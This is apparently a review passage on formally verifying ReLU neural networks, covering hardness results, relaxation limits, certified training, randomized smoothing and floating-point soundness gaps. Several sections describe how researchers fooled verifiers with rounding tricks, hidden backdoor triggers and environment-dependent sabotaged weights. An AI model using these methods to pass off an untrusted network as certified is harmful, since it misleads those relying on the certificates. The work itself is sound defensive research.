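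Measuring how steep a network is over its whole domain is hard too. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study one-layer networks that simply add up their ReLUs, such as

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂) + ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂).

The greatest steepness, measured with Euclidean distance, is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−3, 1). The last two give the longest sum, (−3, 5), so the greatest steepness is about 5.8. With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that deciding whether any of them has a sum of at least a given length is NP-complete.

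Estimating to within a fixed error, such as 1%, is easier when the network has few inputs, but the computation needed rises steeply with the accuracy required. The difficulty also depends on how the distance between two inputs is measured. Froese and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for convex networks when that distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

### What NP-hardness implies for one trained network

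NP-hardness describes how computation time grows across all possible networks and properties. It doesn't show that any particular query is hard, and a trained network may have none of the structure of one translated from a 3-SAT formula. Katz and colleagues compared verification with 3-SAT, which existing solvers often handle reasonably well despite its poor worst case. Recent verifiers settle many queries about the aircraft networks in seconds, even though these networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, could have up to about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, linear pieces by the estimate above.

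Perhaps the hard networks are hard to verify only because of their exact weights, and changing those weights slightly would make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming can be extremely slow on specially constructed problems but is fast on average after small random changes to them.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that there is no general guarantee that random noise in a ReLU network's parameters makes exact verification easy. Each network in the proof encodes a logical formula with m clauses. It has one hidden layer, with four ReLUs per clause and one extra, and weights between −1 and 1. Its highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that can be false at once. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all m clauses can be true together from formulas in which every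 choice of values makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second.

The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, m, so adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias rarely changes the correct answer. The chance that it does is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. A complete verifier that was fast on average over such noise, for every original network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

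Because the problem is NP-hard, no verifier can be sound, complete and run in polynomial time on every network unless P equals NP. Even if P equals NP, such a verifier might be too slow to use, since a running time proportional to the hundredth power of the network's size is also polynomial.

### What makes a query expensive

The amount of computation a complete verifier needs depends largely on how many ReLUs are *unstable*, meaning that they can be on for some inputs in the set and off for others. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe the computation as exponential in this number.

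Whether a ReLU is unstable depends on the range of its input. Suppose a first-layer unit in a digit classifier takes 784 pixels and has no bias. Half its weights are 0.05, half are −0.05, and the input to its ReLU is 2 for one image. Changing every pixel by up to ε can move that input by up to 784 × 0.05 × ε = 39.2ε in either direction, provided that no pixel reaches its limit of 0 or 1.

| Input set | Range of the unit's input | State |
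|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.01 | 1.6 to 2.4 | Always on |
| Radius 0.05 | 0.04 to 3.96 | Always on |
| Radius 0.1 | −1.9 to 5.9 | Unstable |
| Whole domain | −19.6 to 19.6 | Unstable |

More pixels would widen the range in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain adversarial examples, where many small changes add up to a large one. This is why high-dimensional inputs make a network both easier to attack and harder to verify.

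Depth makes verification harder because a verifier can usually compute only approximate ranges for the later layers. Suppose each unit adds up 100 values with weights of average size 0.1. Interval arithmetic can then make the ranges up to 10 times wider at each layer, and up to 1,000 times wider after three layers. The true ranges may be much narrower, but the verifier must treat a ReLU as unstable until it proves that the ReLU is stable.

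A wider input set also makes each case harder to settle. If a ReLU's input ranges from −u to u, the triangle relaxation allows an output as high as u/2 when the input is 0, where the true output is 0. Doubling the range doubles this error. Chiu and colleagues note that methods for tightening bounds usually become less effective at larger radii, because more ReLUs are unstable and the relaxations are looser.

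### From a neighbourhood to the whole domain

An unstable ReLU stays unstable when the input set grows, because the set still contains the two inputs that put it in different states. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to proofs that cover several queries at once. Such a proof must allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any of the queries.

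Over the whole domain, nearly every useful ReLU is unstable. If a ReLU is off for every input, its output is always 0 and a designer can delete it. If it is on for every input, it passes its input on unchanged and a designer can replace it with a weighted sum. So any ReLU that bends the network's function somewhere in the domain must be unstable over it.

The toy network has one stable ReLU and one unstable ReLU. The input to h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) runs from 0 to 2, so h₁ is always on and could be replaced by x₁ + x₂. The input to h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) runs from −1 to 1, so h₂ is unstable. However, h₂ is off throughout any box centered at (0.3, 0.4) with a radius of up to 0.05.

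Local proofs can't simply be merged to cover the whole domain. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that any two handwritten digits in the MNIST test set differ by at least 0.33 in some pixel, so boxes of radius 0.1 around these images never touch. When they enclosed the boxes of similar images in one larger set, the analysis took a long time and failed to prove robustness for most of the boxes.

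Merging worked better partway through the network, where images of the same digit produce more similar values. The BaVerLy verifier starts the joint analysis there and was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking images one by one. It still produces only a list of proofs about collected images.

Das and colleagues obtained a smaller gain with an incomplete verifier by reusing parts of earlier proofs for images in which an attacker can change a few pixels arbitrarily. Their method for choosing where in the network to reuse a proof was 1.13 times as fast on average as an existing method. On some networks, the unstable ReLUs differed so much between queries that reuse was unlikely to save any time.

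### The convex relaxation barrier

The most direct way to handle larger networks is to give up completeness and rely on relaxations alone. According to Chiu and colleagues, methods that propagate linear bounds scale to networks with millions of neurons. Semidefinite programming, a more precise kind of relaxation, remains impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much the linear methods could improve. They showed that many existing verifiers approximate a single ideal method, which replaces each ReLU with its triangle and then finds the best bound those triangles allow. They also proved that solving the *dual*, a standard reformulation of an optimisation problem, leads to the same limit.

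They then computed that best bound for classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. This took more than 22 years of processor time, partly because the ideal method needs separate optimisation problems for the hidden units. The bound was only slightly better than the one from an existing fast method. The smallest adversarial change that an attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the bound could rule out.

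The true limit for each image lies between these two figures, so part of the gap could be due to a weak attack. But the ideal bound also did not come much closer to the exact answers that Salman and colleagues obtained with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method. The relaxation itself must therefore account for much of the gap.

Researchers have found ways past this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter constraints for individual ReLUs, and its fast algorithm outperforms the best possible method based on the triangle relaxation. Other methods relax several ReLUs together.

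Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these methods have a barrier too. Their example has a hidden layer with two outputs, u₁ and u₂. Over the input set, these can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The later layers compute

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is at least 1 for every pair that the hidden layer can produce. A convex relaxation that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. If the verifier relaxes each layer separately, the later constraints can't remove that point, so it can't prove any lower bound above 0.

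Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 would raise the true minimum to 1,000 and leave the computed bound at 0 or below. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large, even if the verifier relaxes all the ReLUs in a layer together as tightly as possible. The problem remains if the verifier relaxes any fixed number of layers together, or if the network uses common smooth functions instead of ReLU.

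Splitting the input set into enough pieces restores exact answers, which is why branch and bound can be complete. Mao and colleagues proved that any ReLU network can be rewritten with extra ReLUs so that their strongest relaxation becomes exact. No relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time can do this.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

Developers can also train a network so that fast bounds work well on it. Salman and colleagues note that the mixed-integer verifier was fast on networks trained with one such method and much slower on conventionally trained ones.

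In the basic version, the training program draws a box around each training image and uses interval arithmetic to bound the scores over the box. It then adjusts the weights to raise the lowest possible score of the correct class relative to the highest possible scores of the others. Adversarial training instead adjusts the weights using only the worst input an attack has found.

This training tends to reduce ordinary accuracy because interval bounds overestimate the range of possible outputs. A network with loose bounds is penalised even if it is robust. The easiest way to tighten the bounds is to make the weights smaller and keep more ReLUs stable inside the boxes, which limits the network's ability to represent complicated distinctions. Salman and colleagues mention a related method that trained networks to be easier for mixed-integer solvers to verify and also made them perform worse.

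Newer methods reduce the loss. One of them, SABR, which Das and colleagues describe, computes the bounds over small, carefully chosen parts of each box, which improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. The bounds no longer cover the whole box during training, but the final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the full box afterwards.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. It depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) reports a digit classifier for which a semidefinite verifier certified only 22% of images. Trying a faster linear verifier first raised certified accuracy to 36% and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. The linear verifier certified some images on which the semidefinite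 verifier had failed to finish.

At most 48% of the images could have been robust, so a perfect verifier might have raised the verified share by up to 12 percentage points. An image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly, so the network's ordinary accuracy must have been at least 48%.

Better bounds can make a much larger difference. On five networks trained without limits on their steepness, Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points, even without branch and bound. The digit classifier described earlier has a certified accuracy of 96.5% with branch and bound and an ordinary accuracy of at least 98.5%, so the guarantee covers nearly all the images the network gets right.

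Certification is harder for photographs. Conventional classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Leino and colleagues' 2021 network labeled 77.0% correctly, with 58.4% certified, so it was more than 13 percentage points less accurate and still had no certificate for about a quarter of the images it labeled correctly.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network's ReLUs. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

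If the original network gives label A to a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then the new classifier also gives label A to every image within Euclidean distance

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and r is about 0.32.

Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The formula comes from the worst case, where the boundary between labels is a flat surface at right angles to the movement and the fraction labelled A falls fastest. The fraction after a move of length t is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches one half when t = r. With any other boundary the fraction falls no faster, so A remains the most common label at every distance below r.

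This proof treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects only the time needed to run it. But nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee is statistical. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get label A, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25. At this confidence level, up to about one in 1,000 certificates could be false.

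This uncertainty comes from the program's own random draws, so the confidence level holds even if an attacker chooses the image, as long as the attacker can't predict the noise. Accuracy measured on natural test images may not hold for images an attacker chooses.

The guarantee also applies to a different classifier from the one the developer trained. The original network may still have adversarial examples close to the certified image, and anyone who runs it without the noise loses the protection. A larger σ allows larger certified distances but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. Labelling each image also takes many runs of the network instead of one.

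### Which of these methods can cover the whole domain

An incomplete verifier can take the whole domain as its input set, and any proof it finds is valid, but it is difficult to get a useful bound over such a large set. Splitting the domain into smaller boxes helps if there are few inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for one that takes 784 pixels.

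Training with boxes around images guarantees nothing about inputs outside those boxes. It may make the network less steep there too, but a verifier would still have to prove that.

Leino and colleagues' networks have a guarantee for every pair of close inputs in the domain. Their method needs only an upper bound on a network's steepness, so it avoids the NP-hard problem of computing the steepness exactly.

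The formula behind randomized smoothing also holds at every image. If the smoothed classifier answered only when p was above Φ(ε/2σ) and otherwise abstained, two images within Euclidean distance ε could never get different labels. If they did, each label would win more than half of the noisy copies at the midpoint between the images, which is impossible. For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 84%.

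If the classifier could compute p exactly, this would be global robustness with abstention for a network of any size. In practice, it has to estimate p by sampling for each new image. A developer can prove before deployment that the ideal classifier is globally robust, but each answer from the sampled version has a small chance of being wrong.

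## Why a proof can fail for the deployed network

Most of the proofs described so far concern an ideal network that adds and multiplies real numbers exactly. The deployed network is a program that rounds after almost every operation, and most verifiers round too. A proof about the ideal network holds for the program only if rounding can't change the answer, and most verifiers don't check that.

### Rounding and the order of addition

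Computers usually store real numbers in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, it can therefore store even whole numbers but not odd ones, and 2⁵³ + 1 lies exactly halfway between two numbers it can store. The usual rounding mode, "round to nearest, ties to even", turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³. The order of a sum then affects its value:

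(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

If the computer always rounded upward, the first sum would be 2.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the main machine-learning libraries use single precision by default. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so each operation can be off by about 6 parts in 100 million. A hidden unit with 784 inputs adds 784 products, in an order that depends on the library and the hardware. Some libraries also compute convolutions with faster formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently.

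Suppose a verifier proves that class A outscores class B everywhere in a box, and that A's smallest lead is 0.0000001. If rounding can shift the lead by up to 0.000001, the program may still output B somewhere in the box. If the smallest lead is 0.1, rounding of that size can't change the result. When a verifier reports only "proved", the user can't tell which case applies.

### When the verifier's own arithmetic is wrong

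A verifier's rounding errors can make its result wrong even for the ideal network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, using MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They designed a tiny one-input network and ran MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of it with different weights, using three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). Every version had a counterexample, but with all three solvers MIPVerify reported that none did.

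They also added a hidden trigger to a published digit classifier, which makes the network change its label for any image that contains it. Anyone can add the trigger to any test image with a change of at most 0.05, so the true error rate at a radius of 0.1 was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against this particular attack: randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verifying. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The change disabled the trigger in about half of the altered networks. In one network where the trigger still worked, MIPVerify now exposed it for 98.3% of test images. They expect other numerical attacks to work despite this defence.

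A more general solution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the verifier's computed ranges always contain the true ones. This makes its proofs valid for the ideal network, but not necessarily for the program.

### When the verifier and the network compute differently

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false proofs for ordinary trained networks without altering any weights. They used MIPVerify on one classifier for handwritten digits and another for CIFAR-10 photographs. They took 32 images from each data set and dimmed each until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Then they searched for a nearby image that the running program labelled differently, within a radius of 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for photographs.

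They repeated the search for five ways in which the PyTorch library can compute convolutions.

| Method | False proofs, digits (of 32) | False proofs, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
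| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The searches succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate. These figures don't estimate how many ordinary images have false proofs, because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. Many of the other searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before Jia and Rinard had found that edge.

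Approximate verifiers have some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that only just holds. But this protection fails if an attacker chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard designed a small network that CROWN certified, and found counterexamples to the certificate under all five methods.

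### When the deployment environment changes the result

The same network file can also give different outputs on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found this in the 2025 verification competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results as a result, one with strict checking and one that allowed counterexamples an error of one millionth. Of the claimed proofs, 433 were counted as wrong only when this error was allowed, and 382 of those came from one tool, SobolBox.

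Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that such an allowance is unsatisfactory because it changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the loosened one. In the 2026 competition, the inputs of a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the outputs violated the property only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool earned its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

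An attacker can exploit these differences. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues designed networks that behave well in one environment and misbehave in another, depending on details such as the precision or order of the operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't help, because it only ensures that the computed bounds contain the ideal network's output, while the misbehaviour appears only in the deployed program.

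### Trained networks and sabotaged ones

How much the gap matters depends largely on who chose the weights. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) compares trained and sabotaged networks using a certifier that computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. Like Leino and colleagues' method, it certifies an image if the top score's lead is larger than the most that lead could shrink within a given Euclidean distance, based on the network's steepness.

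For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

Murray then altered the weights so that the ideal networks hardly changed but the effect of rounding became much larger, by a factor of about a million for the digit classifier. That classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. It also found counterexamples to 204 certificates (2.5%) for a clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The true number of false certificates may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

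The gap therefore seems a minor problem for a network that its own developers trained in the normal way. A false certificate for such a network usually overstates the safe radius by a tiny amount, and the radius was a rough choice to begin with. The main exception is a search for the largest radius a verifier can prove, because the search ends at a radius where rounding matters.

The gap is serious when someone else supplies the network. Jia and Rinard mention a verifier that decides whether to accept an untrusted network, and Zombori and colleagues worry about official certification. In both cases the supplier has a reason to cheat, and neither good accuracy nor a large proved radius is evidence that the supplier hasn't.

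### Catching bugs in verifiers

Verifiers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with rounding. *SoundnessBench* is a set of test problems for finding them. It uses 26 small networks trained to be wrong at particular points that attacks fail to find, which gives 206 properties known to be false. It mixes these with ordinary problems so that developers of verifiers can't assume every property is false.

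The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. For one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of all nine false properties in one of their two modes. Both tools relied on the same library, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library's code treated the step from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width. Its developers have since fixed this. Because verifiers may share code, agreement between two of them can be weak evidence.

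Marabou's error had already affected a 2023 competition, in which the tool reported proofs for every query in a vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample to any of them, but the organisers later found that the results were unsound. The developers suspect a fault in how Marabou works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

*SoundnessBench* is only a test and can miss bugs. Its networks take at most 75 inputs, so they may not trigger bugs that appear only in larger networks. A tool also passes any problem on which it runs out of time.

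The competition includes another set of 100 problems with known answers, half true and half false. Edoardo Manino generated them from logical formulas, using a translation inspired by Katz and colleagues' hardness proof.

For most other competition problems nobody knows the answer in advance, so the 150-point penalty applies only if another tool finds a counterexample. Even if the organisers caught every mistake, a tool could gain points on average by guessing "proved" whenever its chance of being wrong was below 1 in 16, since a correct answer earns 10 points. That risk of error may be acceptable in a contest, but it is too high for verifying a network used in an aircraft.

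In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 queries in the main part. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for it, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These counts include reported violations that came without a counterexample. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers call "vibe-coded" because they had AI write the code, came second. It settled 3,108 queries with no incorrect results listed, but it would be hard to know from the score alone whether all of its proofs are correct.

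### Proof certificates

A verifier can instead produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program checks. For ReLU networks, the certificate can list the cases and, for each one, the multipliers from Farkas's lemma that combine its constraints into a contradiction.

In the earlier example, with y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the property y ≤ 0.6, the certificate would list the two cases of the first ReLU. Adding up the constraints gives y ≤ 0 in one case and y ≤ 0.5 in the other, and both contradict y > 0.6.

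The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each constraint follows from the network, and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the cases. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions, so that the checker can use exact arithmetic and nobody has to trust the solver.

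The certificates can be extremely large because a hard query may have a huge number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

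Few verifiers can produce certificates so far. Some verifiers save time by first replacing the network with a simpler one, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that existing certificate-producing tools do not support this. The paper proposes a certificate in which one part proves the property for the simpler network and the other proves that the result carries over to the original. Ladner and colleagues still describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

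Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic would have exposed MIPVerify's false proofs about Zombori and colleagues' networks. It would expose the pooling bug only if the checker read the network file itself instead of relying on the verifier's faulty translation. It would not prevent the failures found by Jia and Rinard or by Szász and colleagues, because the certificate still describes the ideal network rather than the deployed one.

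### Safety margins and rounding-aware bounds

The simplest precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. This has almost no downside and is sensible for a normally trained network. Jia and Rinard reject it as a guarantee because the rounding error isn't certain to stay within the margin. Murray's sabotaged networks illustrate this, since an attacker who can multiply rounding errors by a million can exceed any margin chosen in advance.

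A guarantee therefore needs a margin calculated from the network itself. For a sum of n products, a standard bound limits the error to

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a minute term for numbers very close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation. The bound holds for every order of addition. Consider again the unit with 784 inputs and weights of 0.05 and −0.05. If every pixel is at most 1, the absolute values add up to at most 39.2. In single precision, where u = 2⁻²⁴, the error is at most about 0.002. In the standard 16-bit format, where u = 2⁻¹¹, the limit is about 18, nearly as large as the greatest value the sum can have.

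Murray carries such bounds through all the layers and adds them to the certificate. Suppose the computed lead at image x is m, and the exact lead falls by at most Lr within distance r. Let E₁ be the largest possible rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ the largest at any point within distance r. The exact lead is at least m − E₁ at x and at least m − E₁ − Lr at any point within distance r. The computed lead at any such point is therefore at least m − E₁ − Lr − E₂. If this last bound is positive for every rival class, the program gives every point within distance r the same label as x.

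This certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's tests and certified nothing for the sabotaged networks at the usual radii. The table gives the share of test inputs that each normally trained network labels correctly and the certifier certifies. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

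| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Particle physics | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are very large compared with the radius. The 62-class character classifier, which has the same layer design, lost less than one percentage point. Checking an image takes a few milliseconds. In the 16-bit format, however, the certifier could not certify anything.

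Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. The theory also covers only fully connected networks on hardware that follows the standard rounding rules. Jia and Rinard warn that methods such as Winograd convolution can invalidate such guarantees, and recommend that verifier developers state which implementations their proofs cover.

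### Integer networks and verified code

Another approach is to change the network so that rounding can't affect it. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum grows too large for its format. A *fixed-point* network has the same advantage, because it stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit.

Jia and Rinard describe how to get exact results on floating-point hardware. If every weight and every hidden value is a multiple of 1/16, then every product and every sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated error stays below 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer. The verifier's arithmetic then matches the program's on every input.

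This removes the numerical gap completely, but developers have to train the network for coarser numbers, and researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks. Exact arithmetic also does not make a network robust. The traffic-sign classifiers in the 2025 competition use weights of only +1 and −1 in most of their layers, yet α,β-CROWN refuted nearly every property for them.

If the network has to use floating-point numbers, researchers can verify the program that implements it. File formats for exchanging networks leave out details such as the order of addition. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the few existing studies therefore usually write the network as a C program and apply software verification tools. This is the most direct answer to the objection that a proof doesn't describe the deployed network, but it makes verification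 much harder. Once every addition and multiplication rounds its result, a ReLU network no longer consists of a manageable number of linear pieces.

The proof then covers one program, and the deployed system has to run exactly that program. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) describes software libraries that prevent this, but notes that they slow the network down and take considerable engineering work. If the order isn't fixed, the proof has to hold for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers, as Zombori and colleagues point out.
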